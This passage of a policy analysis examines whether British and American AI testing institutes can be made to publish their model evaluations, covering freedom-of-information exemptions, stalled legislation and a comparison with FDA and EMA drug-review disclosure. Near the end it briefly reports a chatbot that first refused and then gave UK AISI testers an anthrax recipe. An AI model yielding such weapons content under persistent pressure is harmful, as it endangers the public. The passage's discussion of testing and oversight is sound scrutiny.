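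De Zoete's letter did not settle why Anthropic had withheld the model. Mint, citing Politico, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An anonymous senior US official said this was the policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations. The reported White House request is plausible but rests on unnamed sources. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had withheld a second model within a month.

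On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute had access to the latest generation of models. He named Gemini 4 Argon but did not list all the others, so it is unclear whether UK AISI ever tested Mythos 5.1. He told Reuters that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about how long access will last.

### What a law could have changed

Parliament would have found it hard to make Anthropic hand over Mythos 5.1 by law. It could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering this model there, so regulators would have had no sale to block. Parliament could instead require testing from any developer with a British office, and Anthropic has one in London. But if the US government turned its request into an export control, as it did with Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could obey British law only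 by breaking American law. Requiring UK AISI to publish its findings would not have helped either, because it had none.

Parliament can control its own government more easily. A statute could require ministers to tell Parliament whenever a major developer refuses access to a model, for example within two weeks, and to give the reason if they know it. This would make the science committee's 2024 recommendation a legal duty. Under such a law, MPs would have received an official account by mid-September without a newspaper leak, and Anthropic would not have had to do anything.

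Narayan said that the government had spent weeks talking to Washington and the companies to keep its access, and ministers could reasonably object that a public notice naming Anthropic could have made those talks harder. The law could allow a short delay, or let ministers inform a committee in private first. In this case, though, secrecy protected little, because the Financial Times had already published the story.

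### The promised bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July included a softer version. In November 2024 Kyle said that legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. In its reply to the science committee, the government promised a consultation "shortly", in Radmore's words.

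The consultation does not appear to have opened. In July 2025 a member asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark began her answer with the economic benefits of AI and the case for letting existing regulators oversee most systems (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In a January 2026 House of Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister said that the institute's findings would inform those regulators. That would not necessarily make the findings public.

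Ministers were still undecided in the autumn. On 4 September the science committee's chair asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were enough or the law needed to change (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". When Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, his office announced a new cabinet committee on AI and proposals for an international agreement, but not a bill for the institute.

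With no draft and no consultation, there is no official position on whether a statutory UK AISI would have to publish its findings. Kyle's plan could have helped somewhat, because ministers would have found it harder to stop an arm's-length body from publishing, and the laws that set up such bodies usually require an annual report to Parliament.

But making the testing agreements binding could have made disclosure harder. Any clause giving the developer a say over publication would have become binding too. Parliament also tends to combine inspection powers with secrecy rules. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, for example, makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential information that regulators receive about a firm, unless the firm consents or another exception applies. A similar clause for UK AISI would raise the question, as the consent clause in H.R. 9363 does, of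 whether a company's information includes the results of testing its product.

The best-known AI bill proposed by an individual member is Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which he introduced in 2023 and again in 2025. It would create an AI authority, require companies to appoint "AI responsible officers" and let accredited outsiders audit them. A speaker promoted many of the same ideas in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The bill would not require a government tester to publish its findings, and no private member's bill is known that would. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support.

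Members could also try to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government does intend to pass. It would toughen security rules for essential services and data centres, and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Commons does not allow amendments outside a bill's subject, and it might well reject a duty on UK AISI to publish its tests of AI models on that ground. The Lords applies a looser rule, so a peer would have a better chance of getting the amendment debated.

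## A UK freedom-of-information request for a testing agreement

MPs need a majority or a willing minister to see what UK AISI has found, but anyone, of any nationality, can make a written request to a British public body under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOI Act). The body must say whether it holds the information and supply a copy unless an exemption applies.

Someone who requests UK AISI's testing agreement with Google DeepMind under freedom-of-information law has a fair chance of getting much of it, but a poor chance of getting UK AISI's unpublished evaluation of Gemini 4 Argon through a separate request.

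### Where to send the request

Until July 2026 the requests would have gone to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham then divided DSIT's work among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A requester should now write to the Cabinet Office and ask whether any older records went elsewhere.

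Some agreements are already public. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) promises the institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models for 36 months. The memorandum is voluntary and has no clause on confidentiality or on who may publish test results. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) are similar and also public.

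These are broad statements of intent, and the detailed terms of testing are probably elsewhere. The Google DeepMind memorandum allows for "existing or future binding agreements", and the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a separate research memorandum covering shared data and joint publications. A good request would ask for the research memorandum and any binding agreement, confidentiality agreement or access terms between the company and the institute.

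The request should not ask for much more than the agreement itself, because a government department can refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, which the rules treat as 24 hours of staff time. In September 2025 someone asked the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) for every current and former agreement with a list of technology companies. DCMS withheld everything on cost grounds (*FOI2025/08916*, 2025).

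The Cabinet Office must also "hold" the information. In February 2025, DSIT refused a request for the technology secretary's complete ChatGPT history, partly because the history mixed personal and official use. It explained that only material related to the department's work counted as held. A department also holds information that someone else keeps on its behalf. Test logs on Google's computers would qualify if Google stored them for the institute, but probably not if it kept them for its own purposes.

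### Deadlines, appeals and the veto

The Cabinet Office would have 20 working days to reply. It could take longer to weigh the public interest in disclosure, normally up to another 20 working days. Departments sometimes miss the deadline. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did, and in February 2026 the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gave it 30 calendar days to respond (ICO, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026).

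If the department refuses a request, the requester first asks it to reconsider, which is called an internal review. Official guidance allows 20 working days for most reviews and 40 for complicated ones, but the act sets no limit. The requester can then complain free of charge to the Commissioner, who can read the withheld papers and order their release. The government is turning the Commissioner's office into an Information Commission, a change the regulator hoped to finish during 2026, according to WiredGov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*.

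Either side can appeal within 28 days to the First-tier Tribunal, which can hear new evidence and replace the Commissioner's decision with its own. Further appeals are on points of law. The process can take years. In February 2022, the British Museum first replied to a request about its dealings with the oil company BP, and the tribunal case, *Dr. Garrard C vs ICO and The British Museum* (2025), was still going on long after that.

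Under section 53, a cabinet minister or the attorney general can also veto an order to release exempt information by signing a certificate within 20 working days. They cannot do so if the Commissioner finds that no exemption applies.

The courts have made the veto harder to use. In 2005 Rob Evans, a Guardian journalist, requested letters that Prince Charles had written to ministers. A tribunal ordered their release in 2012, and the attorney general vetoed the order. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled the veto unlawful, and the government published the letters that May. Ministers have since said that they would use the veto only against a decision by the Commissioner, and would otherwise appeal.

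### What people have asked so far

People have used the act to ask mostly about the institute's administration. On 20 September 2024 someone asked how it was choosing guests for a conference in San Francisco and how much public money it would spend. A week later, DSIT's *Response* (2024) disclosed part of the information. The requester complained that it did not fully answer the question about guest selection, and DSIT's *FOI2024-00441* (2024) released more on 7 October. Another requester asked DSIT for the interests that Matt Clifford, an investor and government adviser, had declared for his role at the institute.

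UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (March 2026) reported on a freedom-of-information request by the consultancy Valliance. DSIT confirmed that it had carried out no trials under its memorandum with OpenAI in the seven months since announcing it. Such trials would probably have covered OpenAI's products in public services, not UK AISI's safety tests, which the institute runs under its own arrangements.

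No one is known to have requested the text of a UK AISI testing agreement or an unpublished evaluation. The closest decided cases on the government's dealings with a technology company are about Amazon. On 27 September 2024 someone asked DSIT for records of ministers' meetings with the company about an £8 billion investment. DSIT's *Response* (2024) arrived on 25 October, the last day allowed, and released only some of the records.

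The requester complained, and on 5 December 2025 the Commissioner ruled that DSIT could withhold the rest because disclosure would harm the conduct of public affairs and commercial interests. The summary in the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) lists both grounds as "not upheld", meaning the complaint failed. The process took more than 14 months, without an appeal.

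A similar request to the Treasury also failed, but on different grounds. In January 2026, the ICO accepted that the records still withheld concerned the development of government policy (*HM Treasury*, 2026). The Treasury had released more records at the internal review and again during the investigation, so the requester benefited from complaining despite losing.

Both Amazon cases concern records of discussions, which departments can protect more easily than a signed agreement. The cases are therefore a better guide to a request for the institute's emails with Google DeepMind than to a request for their testing agreement.

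### The exemptions and the public-interest test

Some exemptions are absolute, so a department can refuse without weighing the public interest. For the others, it must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure, which means it must also release the information when the two are equal.

| Section | What it protects | Public-interest test? |
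|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information supplied by, or relating to, MI5, MI6, GCHQ and other listed security bodies | No |
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 27 | Relations with other countries, and information they gave in confidence | Yes |
| 35 | The formulation or development of government policy | Yes |
| 36 | Frank advice and the effective conduct of public affairs | Yes |
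| 41 | Information obtained from someone else in confidence | Not formally, but confidentiality law considers it |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |

Only one of the two security exemptions, section 23, is absolute, although *The Freedom of Information (FOI) Act*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, lists "national security matters" in general as absolute. UK AISI is not one of the bodies listed in section 23. That section would cover a test result that GCHQ supplied to the institute, but a result the institute produced by itself would normally have to come under section 24.

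In July 2025, in a case about a 2017 request for information on post-Brexit trade talks, the Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that a department may add together the public interest in secrecy under several exemptions and weigh the total against the public interest in disclosure. The Cabinet Office could therefore argue that releasing a test report would do a little harm to security, to relations with the United States and to Google's business, and that these harms together justify refusal.

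### Information obtained from someone else

Section 41 would protect most of what Google DeepMind gives the institute, such as a paper describing how Argon's safeguards work. The section covers information that the department obtained from someone else, if that person could successfully sue for breach of confidence over its disclosure. A court would reject such a claim if the public interest justified disclosure, but the law starts from the assumption that people should keep confidences.

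An agreement is different because both sides make it. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), the tribunal held that section 41 did not apply to a contract between the airline Ryanair and the council that owned the local airport, because the council had not obtained the contract's terms from Ryanair. A technical annex that Google DeepMind wrote might still fall under section 41, because it could reveal information that the company already had.

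The institute's own findings, such as test scores, also fall outside section 41, because its researchers produce them and do not obtain them from anyone. As in the American cases, though, section 41 could protect a passage describing a filter that Google explained to the testers, even though civil servants wrote it.

The institute would therefore need other exemptions to withhold most of its conclusions, and nearly all of those require a public-interest test. This helps requesters, but it only obliges the department to weigh the arguments for and against disclosure.

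### How the agreement would fare

The Cabinet Office's most obvious argument against releasing the agreement would be that disclosure would harm Google's commercial interests, which section 43 protects. It would need evidence of that harm. In the Derry case the tribunal refused to guess how disclosure would hurt Ryanair, which had not given evidence. Google would have to explain how a rival could benefit from knowing who approves publication of a government test.

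The government would also struggle to argue that developers expect every agreement to be secret, since it has published memoranda with three developers. It could reply that those memoranda, unlike the detailed terms, were written for the public. Section 35 would be a weak ground for withholding a signed agreement, because officials have finished formulating the policy behind it.

National security is a greater obstacle. In January 2026 the ICO's *Atomic Weapons Establishment* (2026) let the maker of Britain's nuclear warheads withhold even the value of a contract with the computer company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. An AI testing agreement is less sensitive than a warhead maker's contract, but parts of it may describe secure access to unreleased models. The Cabinet Office could black out those parts and release the publication clause.

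Ministers might also invoke section 27, the exemption for harm to international relations, if the agreement is with an American company. They could claim that disclosing the access terms would complicate their talks with the US government about the institute's access to new models. They would need to explain how, because the exemption requires more than a reference to a sensitive subject.

### How the evaluation would fare

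The Cabinet Office might first refuse to say whether an evaluation exists. The act allows this when confirming or denying it would itself cause the harm an exemption is meant to prevent. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked which developers had given UK AISI early access to their latest models, and Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament.

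That answer would be hard to sustain for Argon, because Narayan confirmed in October that the institute was testing it. In 2025 the tribunal considered a similar change of position, over a request about whether the tax authority, HMRC, used generative AI. HMRC had confirmed that it held information, then tried to neither confirm nor deny this. The tribunal compared this to forcing a genie back into its bottle, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*. It also found no evidence that an answer would increase fraud, and gave weight to the need for accountability when government uses AI. But Narayan confirmed only that testing was under way, so the Cabinet Office could still refuse to confirm that a finished report exists.

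It might next say that it plans to publish the results. Section 22 exempts information that a public body already intends to publish, as long as waiting is reasonable and the public interest favours it. Public bodies cannot always rely on this exemption. In September 2025 the ICO ordered the Department for Work and Pensions to disclose its list of AI tools awaiting publication in a government register, apart from those it had already published (ICO, 2025).

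The institute would have a better argument under section 22A, which covers continuing research that should lead to a published report, even if the report won't include the requested information. The department must show that early disclosure would harm the research, the people taking part or the body doing it, and must then apply the public-interest test. UK AISI could say that releasing its test questions would spoil the test.

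The closest case to an unpublished AI evaluation concerns the Home Office's pilots of AI tools for processing asylum applications. Someone requested information about the evaluation of the pilots, and on 8 June 2026 the Information Commissioner let the department withhold it (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The grounds were policy formulation and information provided in confidence. The confidence exemption, section 41, covers only information obtained from someone else, so part of the material presumably came from a contractor or another outsider.

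This is a bad precedent for someone requesting UK AISI's report. The cases differ because the Home Office was deciding whether to use the tools itself, while UK AISI mostly tests products that other people use. But ministers would say that the Argon results inform their pending decision on whether to regulate AI. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office, which now also runs AI strategy, helps that argument. The requester could point out that section 35 gives special weight to disclosing facts that officials use as background to a decision. Those facts include scores, but not advice about what to do with them.

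If section 35 did not apply, the government could try section 36. A minister would have to form a reasonable opinion that disclosure would harm the conduct of public affairs, probably by leading companies to stop giving UK AISI access. The requester could reply that developers kept working with the institute after its earlier unflattering reports.

Findings about weapons or hacking would be the hardest to obtain. Section 24 exempts them if secrecy is reasonably necessary for national security. A minister can sign a certificate confirming this, which the requester can challenge before the tribunal. DSIT has relied on section 24 before, in a case about the 2024 general election. The ICO accepted its claim in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), although DSIT released some of the information during the investigation. Section 38 also exempts information whose release would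 endanger someone's health or safety. The US law has no general exemption of that kind.

The institute would therefore probably withhold an entire recent evaluation. A requester who asked only for the overall score and whether the developer had fixed the problems would have a better chance, because officials could not justify a refusal by citing a dangerous method described elsewhere in the report. The Commissioner judges the public interest as it stood when the department answered, so someone who loses can make a new request after Google withdraws the model or fixes the weakness.

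CAISI may hold a copy of a joint evaluation, and the requester can ask for it under American law. But each government can protect information the other provided in confidence, so the American request might fail because the UK objects.

### How a new law could remove the right to ask

The FOI Act covers companies wholly owned by the public sector and bodies on a list in the act, which ministers can extend. It covers UK AISI because the institute is part of a government department. If Parliament made the institute a separate body, as the government proposed in 2024, the new body would not automatically be on the list.

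Parliament has already created a research body outside the Freedom of Information Act. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 set up ARIA to fund ambitious scientific projects, initially with £800 million. Ministers left it off the list of bodies covered, arguing that answering requests would burden a small organisation that needed to move quickly and take risks. Critics replied that a publicly funded body should be open to public scrutiny, and that DARPA, the US defence research agency on which ARIA was modelled, had to answer requests under US law. Opposition attempts to bring ARIA under the Freedom of Information Act failed.

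The exclusion affects AI safety research because ARIA funds some of it, including a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. People can still ask government departments and universities for their own records of ARIA's work, and the agency must publish an annual report. But they have no right under the act to ask ARIA itself for an unpublished result.

UK AISI already handles freedom-of-information requests as part of a department, so its staff could not argue for an exemption on the grounds that the burden was new. Access to unreleased models would be a stronger argument. Companies that share them might welcome a guarantee that nobody could request their documents, and ministers might offer it to get better access.

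A new law could also leave the institute on the list while making most of its records secret. Section 44 of the FOI Act absolutely exempts information that another law forbids a public body to disclose. Unlike American secrecy laws passed since 2009, a British one does not have to mention freedom of information to have this effect. If the new law made it an offence for staff to disclose "information relating to" a developer, without an exception for the institute's own findings, officials could refuse a request for Argon's score without considering the public interest.

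## How medicines law makes regulators publish their findings

Freedom-of-information laws only work when someone asks for a record, and officials have many grounds for refusing. Medicines regulators have a stricter duty. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new type of drug, whether from an American or a foreign company, it must publish its scientific reviews even if nobody asks for them. These reviews can be unflattering to drug companies, which guard their research closely.

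### Approved drugs in the United States

A company that wants to sell a new drug must submit its trial results to the FDA for approval, and the agency's scientists check the data and write reviews. Under section 355(l) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the government "shall publish" the resulting file, called the action package, on the FDA's website. If the drug's active ingredient is new, the deadline is 30 days after approval. For other drugs, the 30 days start when the agency receives its third FOIA request for the package.

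The FDA must post a summary review within 48 hours of approval, unless it first has to remove confidential material. The summary gives every scientific team's conclusions and explains how the agency resolved disagreements among its staff or with the company. Once a scientific review is final, neither the reviewer nor agency managers may change it. No statute gives CAISI's testers similar protection.

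FDA officials may remove from the package any trade secrets, confidential commercial information and other material that a FOIA exemption covers. NIST could cite the same exemptions if someone requested a CAISI report. But the FDA has to publish the package, so its officials need a reason for each passage they remove.

Unlike CAISI's scores, the FDA's reviews rest mostly on data that companies supplied, yet Congress still requires the agency to publish its conclusions.

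The FDA does not always publish promptly. In *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures to Disclose*, Barbehenn complained for the consumer group Public Citizen that the agency was posting approval packages late. She cited FOIA's time limits and asked the FDA to post every package within three months of approval.

### The European duty covers failures too

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) bars companies from selling certain medicines in the Union without a central authorisation. These include new treatments for cancer, diabetes and HIV. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses each application, normally within 210 days. After a favourable decision, it must "immediately publish" its assessment report and its reasons, with a summary that the public can understand.

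The regulation also requires officials to publish every refusal and the reasons for it. If a company withdraws its application before the EMA gives an opinion, the agency must publish the company's reasons and any assessment report that exists. A company therefore cannot hide a bad assessment by withdrawing just before the opinion.

The EMA must delete commercially confidential information before it publishes a report. The agency decides what qualifies, according to BioPharm International's *EMA Responds to Questions about Confidential Information*. The EMA's *Overview of comments received*, on its draft rules for deletions, distinguishes a "general description" from "details".

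The EMA's duty to publish assessments has not ended disputes over the records behind them, and both companies and members of the public can challenge its decisions. *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, by the German think tank cep, describes a drug company's lawsuit to stop the EMA from giving a redacted report about its product to another company. The drug company lost in the EU's General Court, and the Court of Justice rejected its appeal in January 2020, although one of that court's advisers had recommended sending the case back. People who want documents can also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies but cannot overrule them. One complainant, an organisation that reviews medicines, had sent the EMA 142 requests between 2005 and 2010 and said that the agency had refused or heavily redacted many of the documents.

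The regulation stopped applying in Great Britain at the end of 2020, but the British medicines regulator still publishes assessment reports on drugs it licenses. The EU is preparing a replacement regulation, and the European Parliament adopted its position on the proposal in April 2024 (European Parliament, 2024).

### Why the FDA kept its rejections private

When the FDA decides that it cannot approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. The American duty to publish covers only approvals. If the company fixed the problems and won approval, the FDA usually released the letter in the action package. Otherwise it kept the letter confidential, along with everything else in the application, according to *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025) by Arnold & Porter, a law firm that opposes publishing the letters.

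This secrecy does limited harm because a rejected drug stays off the market. The main exception is when the FDA rejects a new use for a drug that is already on sale. Doctors can still prescribe the drug for that use, and Barbara Mintzes, a pharmacy professor, told The Rheumatologist that the rejection letters would be particularly helpful in such cases. Most AI models resemble this exception. Larkfield could put Alder on sale the day after CAISI found a serious weakness, so customers would need the finding more than patients need most rejection letters.

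The FDA proposed publishing its rejection letters in 2010, long before it did so. Bausch + Lomb objected that the letters could reveal confidential information about trial design, while GSK gave qualified support (BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*). In January 2018 the health news site STAT reported that Commissioner Scott Gottlieb had changed course on publishing them, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Improved Public Information About FDA Rejection Letters* (2025).

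### What companies left out

While the letters were secret, the public learned the reasons for a rejection from the company, if at all. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who had access to the letters, compared them with the companies' press releases in a 2015 paper in the medical journal *BMJ*. The study covered all 61 applications to which the agency's drug centre first responded with a rejection letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided each letter and press release into separate statements and counted how many of the agency's statements the company had repeated.

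| What the FDA told companies | How much appeared in their press releases |
|---|---|
| All 687 statements | 93 (14%) |
| 191 statements about whether the drug worked | 30 (16%) |
| 150 statements about safety | 22 (15%) |
| 32 requests for a new clinical trial | 59% |
| 7 reports of higher death rates among treated patients | 1 |

The first three rows come from *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency* by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The figure for new trials comes from Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections*, and the figure for deaths comes from Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015). Companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, according to AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge*.

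The 14% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they were, because the letters averaged about 11 statements each, some about minor manufacturing problems that few readers would care about. The last two rows are harder to excuse. Investors and patients would surely want to know that more people had died on the drug, and six of the seven companies did not tell them. Securities law already forbids listed companies to mislead investors, but these announcements were still incomplete.

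Disclosure was even rarer when the FDA refused to review an application because it was too deficient. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 such refusals. Companies announced 16 of them and disclosed 35 of the agency's 644 reasons.

Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for AI companies, because they don't have the institutes' reports. When a system card lists no vulnerabilities found by CAISI, as with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, readers cannot tell whether CAISI found none or the company left them out. Lurie's team published totals while the letters were still secret. CAISI or UK AISI could likewise publish how many of its findings appeared in developers' public documents, without naming a company or describing a weakness.

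### Publishing rejections by choice

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters, all for drugs it had since approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most were already public in the drugs' action packages. On 4 September the FDA released 89 more, for pending or withdrawn applications. It promised to publish future letters promptly, with the companies' names but without their trade secrets.

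The legal basis for the policy was weak. FDA regulations treat even the existence of an application as confidential. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said that publishing certain letters was "just not legal", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026). In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the agency to stop, and asked that companies get notice and ten days to object, according to BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*. The company also complained that officials had left confidential details in several letters.

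The FDA paused publication that month. Commissioner Marty Makary, who had championed the policy, left in May. The pause became public in July, and within days the agency posted 14 letters (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026). On 2 October, an official restated the agency's commitment to openness about why it rejects drugs (FDA, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger*, 2026). On 12 November, Liu reported that the disclosures appeared to have stopped (*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026).

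Throughout this period the FDA had a legal duty to publish its reviews of newly approved drugs, which no commissioner could lawfully pause. But officials published the rejection letters by choice, so they could stop. They have asked Congress for explicit authority to publish them and planned a new rule, which would "clarify and expand the discretion" of the commissioner, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. The rule would give future commissioners firmer legal grounds to publish, but they could still decide not to. H.R. 9363 would leave CAISI's director with a similar choice about whether to publish.

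### What makes the duties work, and what AI testing lacks

Duties to publish drug assessments work mainly because companies need a licence. A drug company that dislikes publicity still has to submit its trial data, so the regulator loses no access by publishing. CAISI and UK AISI do not issue licences. Gottheimer's bill and S. 2938 would make testing compulsory, which is the part of licensing that matters most for publication. Britain would find it harder to make testing compulsory alone, because developers could postpone a British release more easily than an American one.

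Drug law also ties publication to the date of approval, so there is little room to argue about when the 30 days began. AI testing has no equivalent date, but Congress could use the model's release. If Larkfield released Alder on 1 March, CAISI would have until 31 March to publish whatever it had found. That rule would not cover models that companies use only internally.

The third condition, a defined list of permitted redactions, partly exists. The freedom-of-information laws in both countries list what officials may withhold, and Congress applied the American list to drug reviews. By contrast, the consent clause in H.R. 9363 would make publication of some material depend on the company's permission. Experts who want better access to FDA rejection letters suggest making companies justify each proposed redaction, as the EMA does. They also suggest that the FDA publish a neutral summary when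 redactions make a letter unreadable (RAPS's *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*).

Courts in both countries can order officials to carry out a specific legal duty, so the fourth condition is met as soon as a legislature creates such a duty. An American plaintiff would also have to show standing. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information that a statute entitled them to see. In later cases, courts have looked more closely at how the lack of information harmed the plaintiff. The drug law partly avoids this problem by tying some of its deadlines to FOIA requests, because people can normally sue when the government refuses their requests.

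### Where the comparison fails

Publishing how to get past Alder's filter could help an attacker, whereas publishing that a drug raises death rates does not help anyone hurt patients. Congress could not just copy the drug statute, because the statute's redactions follow FOIA's exemptions, which do not cover information merely because it is dangerous. A law on AI testing would need its own legal ground for withholding attack methods, and the EMA's distinction between a general description and details would be a sensible starting point.

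Published drug reviews also help the FDA justify letting a product onto the market, and they are based on trials that can take years. CAISI makes no such decision, and it may have only days to test a model. Its results also depend on how hard the testers try. The chatbot that gave UK AISI an anthrax recipe had refused at first, and a less persistent team might have reported that its safeguards worked. Readers could mistake a report that found no problems for official approval, and developers would have an incentive to advertise it that way.

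AI models also change after release much more often than medicines do. European law sorts changes to a medicine by risk. Companies need approval before making the riskiest changes, but can make minor ones immediately and notify the agency afterwards. They must also give the agency new information that might affect its assessment of a medicine's benefits and risks, including bad trial results. In the United States, the FDA must post a quarterly report on new safety signals from its database of side effects.

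An AI law could borrow some of this, for example by requiring a new evaluation when Larkfield retrains Alder and a short public notice when it replaces a filter. But a developer can adjust a model's instructions or safeguards several times a week, far faster than testers could repeat their work. Even a report published on time could describe a weakness that Larkfield had already fixed, or miss one that an update introduced the day before.
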